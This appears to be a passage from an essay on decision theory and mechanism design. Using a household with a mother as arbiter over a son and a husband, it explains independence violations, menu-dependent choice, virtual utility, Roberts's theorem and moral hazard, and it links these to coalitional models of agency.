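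No expected-utility maximizer strictly prefers such a coin toss to both options, because its expected utility is an average of theirs and cannot exceed the higher one. The multiplier λ, her loss per unit of utility promised to the son, is 0.5 here. At that weight the two applications have the same weighted sum, 0.825, so the constraint alone determines the odds.

Economists who study preferences over menus often assume that adding lotteries over a menu's options doesn't change its value. Ergin and Sarver (2012), in *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, justify this on the ground that the chooser could always flip a coin. The assumption holds for an expected-utility maximizer, who gains nothing from a coin. But the mother values the menu of two applications at 0.55 without a coin and 0.575 with one, and the coin helps only if the son trusts it and will abide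 by the result.

Weakening independence slightly does not accommodate her either. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong essay arguing that rational agents may drop the axiom, lists several weaker replacements. One is betweenness, which the essay states only for ties: if two lotteries are equally good, so is any mixture of them. The household meets this condition, because if two admissible lotteries are equally good for the mother, so are their mixtures, and mixtures of inadmissible lotteries are inadmissible. But betweenness normally also requires that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery rank between them, and the mother's coin toss ranks above both applications.

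### Options the son never accepts

Completeness raises a different problem, because the household never knowingly picks an inadmissible option when an admissible one is available. If the only options are *s* and a second flat, *t*, which is above the mother's office and worth (0.9, 0.2), the son leaves whichever she picks, and the neighbour records a break-up instead of a household decision. The neighbour could say that the household doesn't rank the flats against each other, which makes the ranking incomplete, or that it ranks them equally at the bottom, which makes it complete by convention.

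The neighbour can learn more from gambles. An even gamble between *q* and *s* is worth (0.55, 0.55), and one between *q* and *t* is worth (0.75, 0.55). The son accepts both, and the household takes the one with *t*. The neighbour can infer that *t* ranks above *s*, although the household would not settle for either flat on its own. He can rank any two inadmissible options this way, provided that some available option gives the son strictly more than leaving would. The son will then stay if the chance of a bad outcome is small enough. The neighbour could therefore work out the mother's whole utility function.

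This function conflicts with the household's direct choices. Between *p* and *t*, the household takes *p*, because the son would not live in *t*. If each is mixed half and half with *q*, the gamble with *p* has values (0.7, 0.7) and the gamble with *t* has values (0.75, 0.55), and the household takes the gamble with *t*. The result violates independence no matter how the neighbour fills the gaps in his record.

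### Leaving before the draw or after it

All of this assumes that the son decides whether to stay before the draw and keeps to his decision. If he can also leave afterwards, the household becomes coherent. Suppose living without him is worth 0.3 to the mother. If their application fails and they end up in the flat, he leaves, so the outcome *s* is worth 0.3 to her. Applying for *p* is then worth 0.55 to her and applying for *q* 0.45, so she applies for *p*, as she does when choosing between the houses directly. Continuity holds too, because a 60 per cent chance of *p* and a 40 per cent chance of *s* is worth 0.6, the same as *q*. The household maximizes the expected value of one function, which equals *u*₀ for outcomes the son accepts and 0.3 for all others.

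The incoherence therefore comes from the son's willingness to accept a bad outcome for a good chance of a better one. That willingness depends on the mother's promises. Suppose a draw first decides whether they get a house at all, and she picks the house afterwards. Before the draw she promises *q*, since otherwise he would not take part. If they win, they no longer risk ending up in the flat. She prefers *p*, and the son would stay in *p* too, so she now has a reason to break her promise.

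Peter Hammond showed in 1988 why this conflict and the violation of independence go together. *On The Independence Axiom* explains his result as deriving independence from two premises. Dynamic consistency means that people carry out the plans they make. Consequentialism, in the sense used here, means that a choice depends only on what is still possible when it is made. A mother who keeps her promise gives up consequentialism, because she lives in *q* due to a flat that is no longer possible. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this policy resolute choice. *On The Independence Axiom* defends it as rational and argues that outsiders cannot exploit people who follow it.

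If the mother cannot bind herself, the son foresees that she will switch to *p*, expects only 0.35 from the draw, and leaves before it takes place. A binding promise would have kept him. *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework* (Chew and Epstein, 1990) models a saver in a similar position by treating the person at each date as a separate player who takes the later players' choices as given. The saver's behaviour is then consistent over time even though the saver's preferences are not. The mother's plans would be consistent in the same way, but she and her son would lose arrangements that both would have liked.

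### A claim that grows with the menu

So far the son has compared each option with leaving. He might instead compare it with what else his mother could have done for him, much as people in ultimatum games give up money to reject stingy offers. Let his reservation utility be half the utility he would get from his favourite option on the menu. The three options, with the mother's utility first, are *a* = (3, 1), *b* = (2, 2) and *c* = (0, 4).

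| Menu | Least the son accepts | Admissible | Household picks | Mother's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*} | 1 | *a*, *b* | *a* | 3 |
| {*b*, *c*} | 2 | *b*, *c* | *b* | 2 |
| {*a*, *c*} | 2 | *c* | *c* | 0 |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 2 | *b*, *c* | *b* | 2 |

The household picks *a* over *b* when those are the only options, but picks *b* when *c* is also available, which violates WARP. Its choices from pairs are also cyclic, since it picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. No ranking fits these choices, so no utility function represents them, whether or not the options involve risk. Yet the mother's tastes and the son's rule are the same in every row.

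She would also give up as much as one unit of utility to have *c* removed from the menu, even though the household does not choose *c* when all three options are available. She gets 2 from the full menu and would get 3 without *c*. When the son's reservation utility is fixed, she never has a reason to remove an option, because an unwanted option does not lower her utility.

Paying to remove *c* works only if the son bases his claim on the current menu. If he knows that *c* was available until his mother removed it, he may still demand 2. The same condition matters in *Ashamed to be selfish* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2012), which models someone who divides payoffs with a passive recipient. The recipient sees which division the person picks from the set but not how the person came to face that set. Picking anything other than the fairest division causes shame, so the person may prefer a set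 with no very fair division in it. The recipient cannot leave, but shame has the same effect on the person as the son's threat has on his mother.

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models people who first rank menus and later choose from them, such as a dieter who would prefer a restaurant with no cake. Someone has a preference for commitment if they strictly prefer part of a menu to the whole. Every option has a long-run utility and a temptation utility. The person chooses the option with the highest sum of the two, and the value of the menu is that sum minus the highest temptation utility on the menu. Tempting cake on the menu therefore makes the dieter worse off even if they resist it, so people who resist temptation can also want fewer options, though this wish is usually taken as a sign of weak will.

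Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, found laboratory evidence for that cost. She gave subjects a tedious task and asked whether they preferred a menu with or without the option of reading a story during it. She then randomly assigned the menu with the story to some who had preferred the other, to see whether they resisted. She classed a quarter to a third of her subjects as wanting the restriction even though they expected to resist.

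The mother resembles the dieter only in part. The dieter always picks the option with the highest sum, and each option's sum is the same on every menu, so these choices satisfy WARP. Adding cake to the menu makes the dieter worse off without reversing the order of the other dishes, but adding *c* changes the household's choice between *a* and *b*. The temptation formula also cannot reproduce how the mother ranks menus. To her, {*a*, *b*} is as good as *a* alone, so under the formula *b* cannot be more tempting than *a*. {*b*, *c*} is as good as *b* alone, so *c* cannot be more tempting than *b*. It follows that *c* is no more tempting than *a*. The formula would then make {*a*, *c*} worth as much to her as *a* alone, which is 3, but it is worth 0.

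Gul and Pesendorfer also assume set betweenness, the condition that when two menus merge, the merged menu is no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. The mother's ranking satisfies this with one component but can violate it with two. With one, the claim on the merged menu is the larger of the two original claims, so one menu's choice stays admissible and nothing new becomes admissible. In the two-component example, the husband, like the son, insists on half the best he could get, and utilities are listed in the order mother, son, husband.

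- The first menu contains (3, 2, 1) and (0, 4, 2). The son insists on 2 and the husband on 1, so the mother can have her 3.
- The second menu contains (3, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 4), and she can have 3 again, with the men's roles reversed.
- On the merged menu both men insist on 2. Each of her favourites now leaves one of them short, and she gets 0.

*Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) likewise argues that set betweenness is too strict an account of what a tempted but otherwise rational person might do.

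Other theorists keep a modified form of WARP for choices that depend on the menu. Borah and Garg describe a decision maker who resists temptation partly through "normative elimination", and they base the model on an axiom called "WARP with norms". The mother also eliminates options before she chooses, but because of the son's demands rather than a norm of her own. A neighbour who knew the son's rule could see that she maximizes *u*₀ over the options he leaves her.

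### Contracts that come before the news

In the housing example, the household violated independence because of how the son viewed a gamble. It can also violate independence when he would accept every arrangement whatever happened, if the mother must choose one before a risk resolves. Suppose she and the son must sign a contract for the year before they know whether the family shop will have a busy year or a quiet one. He is willing to sign any of three contracts. The first gives her 10 in a busy year and 0 in a quiet one, the second gives her 0 in a busy year and 10 in a quiet one, and the third gives her 6 in either.

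She signs the first contract if a busy year is certain and the second if a quiet year is certain, and gets 10 either way. At even odds, each of those contracts averages 5, so she signs the third and gets 6. An expected-utility maximizer who values two prospects at 10 each also values a coin toss between them at 10. This household would turn down a sure 7 if it knew which kind of year was coming, but would accept it at even odds.

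If π is the probability of a busy year, the best she can get is

*V*(π) = max{10π, 10(1 − π), 6}.

The graph of *V* falls from 10 to 6, stays level between π = 0.4 and π = 0.6, and rises back to 10. It is convex, meaning that the value at any mixture of two probabilities is at most the same mixture of their values. This holds for any list of contracts that does not depend on π. The best contract at the mixture earns her the weighted average of what it would earn at the two original probabilities, and at each of those she could do at least as well with the contract that is best there.

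The cost is also the value of early news. If she learned what the year would be like before signing, she would get 10 in either case, so at even odds the news is worth 4 to her. An observer who sees how much she wants the news, but doesn't see the contracts, might think she simply likes to know early. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for people who care when uncertainty resolves, and whose choices no single utility function on payoffs can represent. *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) explains such preferences by choices that the observer does not see. *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (Machina, 1984) considers a related representation for a slightly more general class of preferences.

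Ergin and Sarver illustrate the idea with someone who may get a promotion in a few years. If she hears now that she will get it, she can start spending more. An economist who cannot observe her savings or debts would see only that she prefers to know early. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, also distinguish a pure taste for early news from the value of news about income for planning. The mother values early news only for planning, because all she gains from it is a better contract.

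This supplies a defence of the arbiter. Economists call such a preference induced, because it results from an underlying preference and a choice still to be made. If the neighbour also recorded which contract the mother signed, he would find that she ranks every pair of a contract and a probability by her expected utility, as the axioms require. The violation appears only when he leaves out the contract and ranks the odds alone. The defence also covers the houses. In her own utility, applying for *p* is worth 0.65 and applying for *q* 0.55, so her tastes satisfy independence there too. She applies for *q* because the son would not stay for *p*, and this would be an error only if she had a better option available.

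The defence shows that the mother is coherent, but the household is still incoherent. A neighbour still can't predict what the household will do from a single utility function over outcomes. If he uses the mother's, he will wrongly predict that the household will apply for *p*.

Sarver (2018) proved in *Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences* that if the sure amount a person finds as good as each gamble is convex in the probabilities, we can always describe the person as choosing the best from a set of expected utilities. The proof uses the fact that a convex function is the upper edge of a family of straight lines, each of which is an expected utility. Sarver interprets this as one person adapting her attitude to risk to the gamble she faces, with no contract and no second party. He cites evidence that people will pay much less than half the price of full insurance for a policy that pays out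 only half the time. So a convex pattern does not show that an arbiter is at work, because one person's choices can produce it.

An arbiter does not always produce it either. The list of available contracts must stay the same as the odds change, and a participation constraint in expected utility can change that list. Suppose the son signs only if he expects at least 5, and there are two contracts. The first always gives the mother 10, and gives the son nothing in a busy year and 10 in a quiet one. The second always gives her 4 and him 5. If a quiet year is certain, he signs the first and she gets 10. If a busy year is certain, he refuses the first and signs the second, and she gets 4. At even odds he expects exactly 5 from the first, so he signs it and she gets 10, which is more than 7, the average of her payoffs in the two certain cases.

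The mother now prefers to sign before the news arrives, because the son will accept a bad busy year only while a good quiet year is still possible. They are in the same position as the household that planned how to divide 100 or 200 before knowing which it would have.

When she can also randomize among a finite list of contracts, her best attainable value is

*V*(π) = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over contracts of E[*u*₀ + λ(*u*₁ − *r*)],

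where E is the expected value at probability π. For each fixed λ, the maximum is convex in π, by the same argument as before. But the multiplier depends on π, and the lowest of many convex curves need not be convex. Ergin and Sarver show that someone who always prefers late news behaves as if a hostile nature chose an action to hurt her after the first news arrived. At even odds the mother too prefers late news, but all that early news would bring is a son who knows that the year will be busy and refuses to sign.

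## Components with private tastes

In most of the cases so far, the mother knew what the son wanted and only had to keep him in the house. When only he knows his tastes, she also has to give him a reason to report them honestly, as with the move to the cheaper town. She still has to do this when money passes between them at a one-to-one rate. Such payments kept the Pareto weight at 1 and led the household to whatever was worth most in total when his tastes were known, but it can end up with something worth less when they are private.

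### A workshop for a son of unknown type

Suppose the mother can add a workshop to the house. A workshop of size *q* costs her *q*²/2, and the son pays her *t* for it. He values each unit of space at 3 if he is the high type and at 2 if he is the low type, so his utility is 3*q* − *t* or 2*q* − *t*. The son knows his type, but the mother considers the two equally likely. He is just willing to stay with no workshop and no payment, so his reservation utility is 0.

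If she knew his type, she would add space until the next unit cost her as much as it was worth to him. At size *q* the next unit costs about *q*, so she would build 3 units for the high type and 2 for the low type. She would charge the full value, 9 for the high type and 4 for the low type. Her profit would be 4.5 or 2, an average of 3.25.

These offers fail when she doesn't know his type. A high type who claims to be low gets 2 units, worth 6 to him, for a payment of 4. So he lies, and she builds the smaller workshop whichever type he is and earns 2.

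Write *q*₃ and *t*₃ for the size and payment she offers the high type, who values a unit at 3, and *q*₂ and *t*₂ for those she offers the low type. Two constraints limit what she can charge:

2*q*₂ − *t*₂ ≥ 0 and 3*q*₃ − *t*₃ ≥ 3*q*₂ − *t*₂.

The participation constraint keeps the low type in the house, and the incentive constraint stops the high type from posing as the low type. She raises both payments until both constraints hold exactly. The low type then pays 2*q*₂, which is all his workshop is worth to him. The high type could take the same workshop, worth 3*q*₂ to him, for 2*q*₂, so she has to leave him a surplus of at least *q*₂. This surplus is his rent, and it grows with the size of the workshop she offers the low type.

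If the probability of the high type is *p*, her expected utility is

*p*(3*q*₃ − *q*₃²/2 − *q*₂) + (1 − *p*)(2*q*₂ − *q*₂²/2).

The best *q*₃ is still 3. A little more space for the low type earns her 2 − *q*₂ per unit when he is low and costs her 1 per unit in rent when he is high. These balance when

*q*₂ = 2 − *p*/(1 − *p*).

When the two types are equally likely, *q*₂ is 1, so she builds the low type the workshop she would build for someone who valued a unit at 1. Her expected utility is 2.5, compared with 2.25 if she had kept the sizes at 3 and 2 and paid the high type a rent of 2. Shrinking the smaller workshop from 2 to 1 loses her 0.5 if the son is the low type and saves her 1 if he is the high type.

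| Probability of high type | Low type's workshop | Low type pays | High type pays for 3 units | High type's rent | Mother's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 7.33 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3.00 |

When the high type is likely enough, the arbiter excludes the low type, because serving the low type would leave the high type more expected rent than the arbiter could expect to collect from the low type.

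She cannot do better with a cleverer scheme, such as several rounds of haggling. By the revelation principle, whatever a scheme can achieve, some scheme that makes honesty worthwhile can achieve too. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains this by imagining a trustworthy mediator who asks everyone for their private information, works out what each would have said and done under the strategies they would settle on in the original scheme, and carries out the result. Anyone who gained by lying to the mediator could also have gained by changing his own strategy in the original scheme, so he would not have settled on that strategy.

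The principle assumes that the mother keeps to her plan, and Golosov and colleagues note that the usual proof requires few other assumptions. Once the son has accepted 1 unit for 2, switching to a workshop of 2 units for 3.6 would make both better off. She has to rule out this second deal for the same reason she couldn't raise her offer for the move after a refusal.

### Virtual utility

The value of 1 that the mother acts on is the low type's virtual value per unit. Myerson developed the idea for auctions, where a seller does not know what the bidders would pay (Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*). When a bidder's value *v* can lie anywhere in a range, his virtual value is

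*v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*),

in the notation of Nisarg Shah's lecture slides. *F*(*v*) is the probability that the value is at most *v*, and *f*(*v*) is the probability density at *v*. The fraction compares how many higher types would collect rent with how likely this type is. In the workshop example, the corresponding ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the gap of 1 between the two values.

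Suppose a seller who has no use for an object faces one buyer, whose value *v* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer's virtual value is 2*v* − 100, which is negative when *v* is below 50, so the seller should ask 50 and keep the object if the buyer refuses. This brings in 25 on average. The lecture notes *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025), from Brown University, prove that expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of whoever gets the object. Here the buyer pays half the time, and his virtual value then averages 50, which again gives 25.

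In *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, Bulow and Roberts showed that the seller's problem is virtually identical to that of a monopolist who charges different groups different prices. A monopolist looks at marginal revenue, which is below the price because selling one more unit means charging the other customers less. For the buyer above, marginal revenue is also 2*v* − 100.

In Myerson's theory, a seller facing several bidders gives the object to the one with the highest virtual value. Suppose the mother auctions the spare room. The husband's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the son's anything from 0 to 200. For a value of *v*, the husband's virtual value is 2*v* − 100 and the son's is 2*v* − 200. If the room is worth 80 to the husband and 120 to the son, the husband gets it, because his virtual value is 60 and the son's is 40. According to Myerson, favouring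 the bidder with the lower ceiling discourages the other from understating a high value.

Outside auctions, the general formula uses the multipliers on the constraints. Salamanca (2018), in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, states it for any finite number of players and types. With one component of two types, the virtual utility of the low type is

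[(λ₂ + α₂₃)*U*₂ − α₃₂*U*₃] / *p*₂.

*U*₂ and *U*₃ are the son's utilities from the same workshop and payment if he is the low type or the high type, respectively, and *p*₂ is the probability that he is the low type. λ₂ is the multiplier on the low type's participation constraint. α₃₂ is the multiplier on the constraint that the high type must not gain by claiming to be low, and α₂₃ is the multiplier on the reverse constraint, that the low type must not gain by claiming to be high.

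At equal odds, λ₂ is 1. If the low type demanded one more unit of utility, the mother would have to cut his payment by 1 and then cut the high type's by 1 to keep him honest. α₃₂ is 1/2, because making honesty worth one more unit to the high type costs her 1 half the time. α₂₃ is zero, since a low type would lose by claiming to be high. The formula gives

2[(2*q* − *t*) − ½(3*q* − *t*)] = *q* − *t*,

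which is the utility of someone who values a unit at 1. The high type's virtual utility is just his real one, 3*q* − *t*, because nobody is tempted to pretend to be him.

The minus sign distinguishes an incentive multiplier from a Pareto weight. The term −α₃₂*U*₃ subtracts the utility the son would get from the low type's workshop if he were the high type. Nobody experiences that utility, because the low type isn't the high type, and a high-type son doesn't get that workshop. A positive weight on the low type's real utility cannot replace this term. A planner who put a weight of one half on the son would also build 1 unit, but would want to charge him without limit, because the planner would value each unit of money twice as much in his mother's hands as in the son's.

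Pareto weights still exist at the level of the whole plan. An honest plan is incentive efficient if no other honest plan is better for every type of every player. Salamanca proves that an honest plan has this property if and only if suitable nonnegative weights and multipliers exist, with the weights applied to each type's expected utility. Given these weights and multipliers, the plan always picks a decision that maximizes the sum of virtual utilities.

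In Myerson's terms, the high type "jeopardizes" the low type. According to *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (Myerson 1982), virtual utility exaggerates how far a type's preferences differ from those of the types that jeopardize it. In an example from Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, a seller knows whether his goods are good or bad. He would sell good ones for 40 a unit, but a seller of bad ones is tempted to pass them off as good, so the seller of good ones counts as if he needed 50. In one efficient plan, the seller of good ones sells only a third of his supply, at 50 a unit, while the seller of bad ones sells everything at 30. Selling so little proves that the goods are good, because a seller of bad ones would not gain by doing the same. Myerson derives a similar correction for hidden effort, with actions in place of types.

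The idea also covers bargaining between two components who both have private tastes. In the 2007 lecture, a seller values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 20 or 100, each with equal odds. Both can gain from trade unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. But if a mediator always sets the price halfway between the two reported values, the plan fails because a seller whose value is 0 expects to gain 30 by reporting it honestly and 45 by claiming 80.

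No other prices would let every mutually beneficial trade happen without outside money. If the eager seller claimed a value of 80, he would still sell half the time, at an average price of at least 80, because a seller who really valued the object at 80 would refuse a lower average price. Honest reporting must therefore give him an expected gain of at least 40, and the same reasoning applies to a buyer whose value is 100. Each trader is eager half the time, so these gains total at least 40 on average, but trade produces an average of only 35. The mediator must either add an average of 5 from elsewhere or let some beneficial trades fail. Under the plan that loses the fewest, a mutually beneficial trade fails one time in twelve.

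Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984) extended Nash's bargaining solution to such cases. The solution is an honest plan that is both efficient and equitable when the players' gains are measured in virtual utility. In the trading example, a reluctant trader and an eager one make a deal only half the time, on terms that give the reluctant one all the gains. Because they trade only some of the time, their virtual gain from trade must be zero, so the seller who would accept 80 is treated as if he needed 100.

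### When beliefs enter the household's utility

Suppose the son is the low type and his tastes never change. One year, the mother thinks he is equally likely to be a high or a low type, and the household builds a workshop of size 1 for a payment of 2. Another year, with a workshop to build in a new house, she thinks the probability that he is a high type is only 1/4, and the household builds one of size 1.67 for a payment of 3.33. Both workshops were possible in both years, and the son would have accepted either one, since each gives him a payoff of 0. The neighbour has therefore seen a violation of WARP, and this time he can't remove it by counting only the options that the son would accept.

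He could instead fit a new utility function each year, using the son's virtual utility and the mother's actual utility. The son's part would be *q* − *t* in the first year and 1.67*q* − *t* in the second. Expected-utility theory doesn't allow this, because an outcome's utility has to stay the same whatever anyone believes.

The neighbour also can't explain the change by uncertainty in the household, since the son is part of the household and knows his own type. A single expected-utility maximizer who planned in advance for both types would choose the best workshop for each one separately, 3 and 2, whatever the odds. Because of the incentive constraint, the household's choice for a low type depends on what a high type would have done and on how likely the mother thought it was that her son was a high type.

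The mother herself is coherent. Her two constraints do not contain *p*, so the same honest plans are open to her whatever she believes, and she picks the one with the highest expected utility. Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* makes this point about sellers, for whom designing an auction is a decision under uncertainty like any other and requires their best estimate of the probabilities. The mother has to choose before she knows the son's type, just as she had to sign a contract before knowing what kind of year the shop would have. At equal odds, she would pay up to 0.75 to learn his type first.

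The distortion can disappear if the components' tastes are correlated. Myerson gives an example with two bidders who each value an object at 10 or 100. Whatever one bidder's value is, the other's is the same with probability 2/3. The seller always sells to a bidder with the highest value, at that value. A bidder who reports 10 must also take a side bet, paying 30 if the other reports 100 and receiving 15 if the other reports 10. On average, the bet is worth 0 to a bidder whose value really is 10, but it loses 15 for a bidder whose value is 100. That loss exactly cancels the average gain from falsely reporting 10 to buy at the lower price.

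The object then always goes to someone who values it most, so the allocation maximizes the sum of the bidders' real utilities. The seller earns the whole value, 70, and the bidders collect no rent. The scheme relies on bidders who are risk-neutral and willing to sometimes pay 30 without getting the object. It also has another equilibrium in which both always claim 10, although Myerson describes a variant that removes it. If the seller can never pay the bidders, it can earn at most 66.67.

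### Rules under which honesty is always best

The mother's plan for the workshop depended on her beliefs because she wanted the highest average payoff for herself. She might instead want a rule that makes honesty best for each component whatever the others report, and that still works if their tastes turn out to be nothing like what she expected. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that this leaves her little choice. Suppose payments are possible, each component may value the outcomes in any way at all, and the rule can lead to at least three different outcomes. Then the rule must always pick an outcome *a* that maximizes

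*w*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*a*) + … + *C*(*a*),

where *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the components' values in money. The weights *w* are nonnegative, at least one of them is positive, and neither they nor the constants *C*(*a*) change with what the components report. With only two outcomes, other rules also work.

The constants can reflect the arbiter's own interest. Suppose the household is choosing a town, both weights are 1, and the mother uses her own values as the constants.

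| | Coast | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's value, used as the constant | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Son's value | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Husband's value | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Sum | 120 | 130 | 120 |

The rule picks the city. Each man does best by reporting honestly if he pays the amount by which his report lowers the others' total. Without the husband, the coast would win with 100, and the other two get only 80 from the city, so he pays 20. That leaves him with 30, which is more than the 20 he would get from the coast if he understated his wish for the city. The son's report doesn't change the outcome, so he pays nothing and keeps 20. If he claimed that the coast was worth 90 to him, he would get the coast but owe 60, leaving him with 10.

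Under a rule like this, the household looks much more like an agent. For given tastes, it ranks the towns by a weighted sum of the components' utilities, and a component's weight stays the same when his tastes change. The requirement that everyone be honest caused the trouble with the workshop, but here it seems to guarantee fixed weights.

Roberts's theorem applies to one rule and one set of outcomes. The arbiter can still choose a different rule, with different constants, when her beliefs or the menu change. The workshop plan can take Roberts's form, with a weight of 1 on the son and a constant for each size equal to minus the price the mother charges for it. The weight stays at 1, but the constants change with her beliefs. When the probability of a high type is 1/2, she charges 2 for 1 unit and 8 for 3 units. When it falls to 1/4, she charges 3.33 for 1.67 units and 7.33 for 3 units.

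The auction of the spare room also fits the form. The room goes to the man with the higher score, which is 2*v* − 100 for one and 2*v* − 200 for the other, and stays with the mother if both scores are negative. So the weights are equal, and the constants −100, −200 and 0 come from her beliefs about the highest value each man could have.

Most optimal auctions do not use fixed weights. Suppose the husband's value is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, but the son's is more likely to be high, with a density that rises in proportion to the value over the same range. The husband's virtual value is still a straight line, but the son's is now a curve. The husband needs a value above about 53 to beat a son who values the room at 60, and above about 79 to beat one who values it at 80. He needs 100 to match a son at 100. Fixed weights would raise the husband's threshold by the same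 amount for each rise of 20 in the son's value, but here it rises by about 25 and then by about 21.

This auction allows payments and has three outcomes, and each man does best by telling the truth whatever the other reports. Roberts's theorem does not apply because it lets a component care about every outcome, including who else gets the room, whereas each man here cares only whether he gets it himself. With tastes this simple, telling the truth is best for each man as long as a higher report never loses him the room and the winner pays the lowest value he could have reported and still won. Many rules that do not maximize a weighted sum of the men's values meet both conditions.

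### Choosing without money

The theorem also depends on payments. If the household chooses a town and no money changes hands, the son can claim that the coast is worth 90 to him, which brings its total to 140, and move there without paying anything. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that a rule without payments must have a dictator if it involves no chance, it can lead to at least three outcomes, people may rank those outcomes in any order, and honesty is always best for each person. The rule always picks the dictator's favourite among the outcomes it can reach.

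Lotteries help only slightly. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that even if people report full utility functions and the rule can use chance, the rule must be a random dictatorship, provided that it picks the outcome everyone likes best whenever there is one. Each person's favourite wins with a fixed probability, regardless of how strongly that person prefers it.

A household with one dictator is coherent, and its revealed preference is his, but a household under a random dictatorship usually isn't coherent. Suppose a fair coin is flipped for each menu to decide whether the husband or the son gets his favourite. The husband likes the coast best, then the city, then the mountains. The son likes the mountains best, then the coast, then the city. The household then picks the coast over the mountains half the time, and the mountains over the city half the time. An observer who takes this for indifference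 would expect the household to be indifferent between the coast and the city too, but it always picks the coast because both men prefer it.

The mother can avoid these results when the men can influence fewer outcomes or have fewer possible tastes. If she ignores both men, neither has a reason to lie. She can also reduce the list to two towns and let the men decide under a rule in which a vote for a town never counts against it. If the towns lie along one railway line and everyone prefers towns nearer to his favourite, she can ask each man for his favourite, add her own, and pick the middle one of the three. Neither man can then move the result closer to his favourite by lying.

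### Whether a weighted average can be honest

The same problem arises with subagents in agent foundations research. Richard Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* proposed treating an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests and bargain with one another. In 2025 Ngo argued against expecting such a coalition to maximize a weighted average of its members' utilities, although Harsanyi's theorem suggests that it would. An observer who knew everyone's utilities could build that maximizer, but the members can learn each other's utilities only by asking, and any of them can lie. Ngo concluded that subagents who cannot guarantee each other's honesty will prefer a decision procedure that each does best by following. His examples include voting between two options, choosing a subagent at random, and dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose.

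For subagents without money or anything like it, the dictatorship results support him. A weighted average rewards exaggeration, and with more than two outcomes and unrestricted tastes, essentially the only rule that doesn't reward misreporting is to choose a subagent at random. Cut-and-choose doesn't fully avoid the problem. Suppose half a cake is chocolate and half vanilla, the cutter likes both equally, and the chooser wants only chocolate. A cutter who knows this can put just over half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser takes the first piece, and the cutter gets about three quarters of the cake, more than the half that an even cut guarantees.

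If the subagents can pay each other or the arbiter, Ngo's claim is too broad. Under Roberts's conditions, the only rules that always make honesty the best strategy are those that maximize a weighted sum of the subagents' values, possibly with a constant added for each outcome. Ngo suggests that subagents could bid for the right to carry out their plans, which would give them a currency. If they have a currency, the need for honest reports is not by itself a reason to give up a weighted average.

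A composite agent may fail to maximize a weighted average of its components' utilities when the components need an incentive to report their tastes honestly and are free to leave. In Myerson's trading example, maximizing the equally weighted average would mean trading whenever the buyer valued the object more than the seller did. Payments could make both traders honest, but because either can walk away, someone would have to put in at least 5 on average. A self-interested arbiter has no reason to pay this if she can keep more by letting some trades fail.

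Critics of Ngo's view object that members of a coalition would never settle for an arrangement if another were better for all of them, and that an arrangement that can't be improved in this way maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. When tastes are private, the members can reach only arrangements that give no member a reason to lie about its tastes. The best of these maximize a weighted sum of the expected utilities of every type each member might have been. But in choosing a particular outcome, the members maximize a sum of virtual utilities, which depend on how likely the other types were.

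## Weights that move with events

In the cases so far, a component's weight depended on the menu, the value of leaving, and the odds of each type at the time the household chose. When people live together for years, past events can also change their weights. The husband's weight may rise after a good year in a shop he runs unwatched. The son's may rise after he turns down a job offer or makes a forecast that comes true. Each of these events changes the weight by a different rule.

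### Effort that the arbiter cannot see

Suppose the husband runs the family shop and the mother cannot see how hard he works. The shop has a good year with probability 0.8 if he works hard and 0.5 if he doesn't. The mother doesn't mind risk, so her utility is the money she keeps. The husband dislikes risk, and his utility is twice the square root of his pay, minus some amount if he works hard.

An observer can infer the husband's weight *w* from his pay *s*, just as he could infer the son's weight from the son's share of a sum of money. One more unit of money adds 1 to the weighted sum if the mother gets it, and *w* × *u*′(*s*) if the husband does, where his marginal utility *u*′(*s*) is the utility he gets from one more unit of pay. These two amounts must be equal, so *w* = 1/*u*′(*s*), which is √*s* for this utility function. If he earns 4, his weight is 2.

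If the mother could watch the husband, she would require him to work hard and would pay him the same amount in good years and bad. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general result, the Borch rule, under which the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities is the same in every state of the world and equals λ, the multiplier on the participation constraint. The husband's weight would then be the same whatever happened to the shop.

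When she can't watch him, his weight has to depend on the results. The condition comes from Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, and Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, gives it for two levels of effort:

1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ(1 − *f*ₗ(*x*)/*f*ₕ(*x*)).

Here *x* is the result, *f*ₕ(*x*) is its probability if he works hard, *f*ₗ(*x*) is its probability if he doesn't, and μ is the multiplier on the incentive constraint. Suppose λ is 2, μ is 1, and the probability of a good year is 0.8 if he works hard and 0.5 if he doesn't. After a good year his weight is 2 + (1 − 0.5/0.8), or 2.375. After a bad year it is 2 + (1 − 0.5/0.2), or 0.5.

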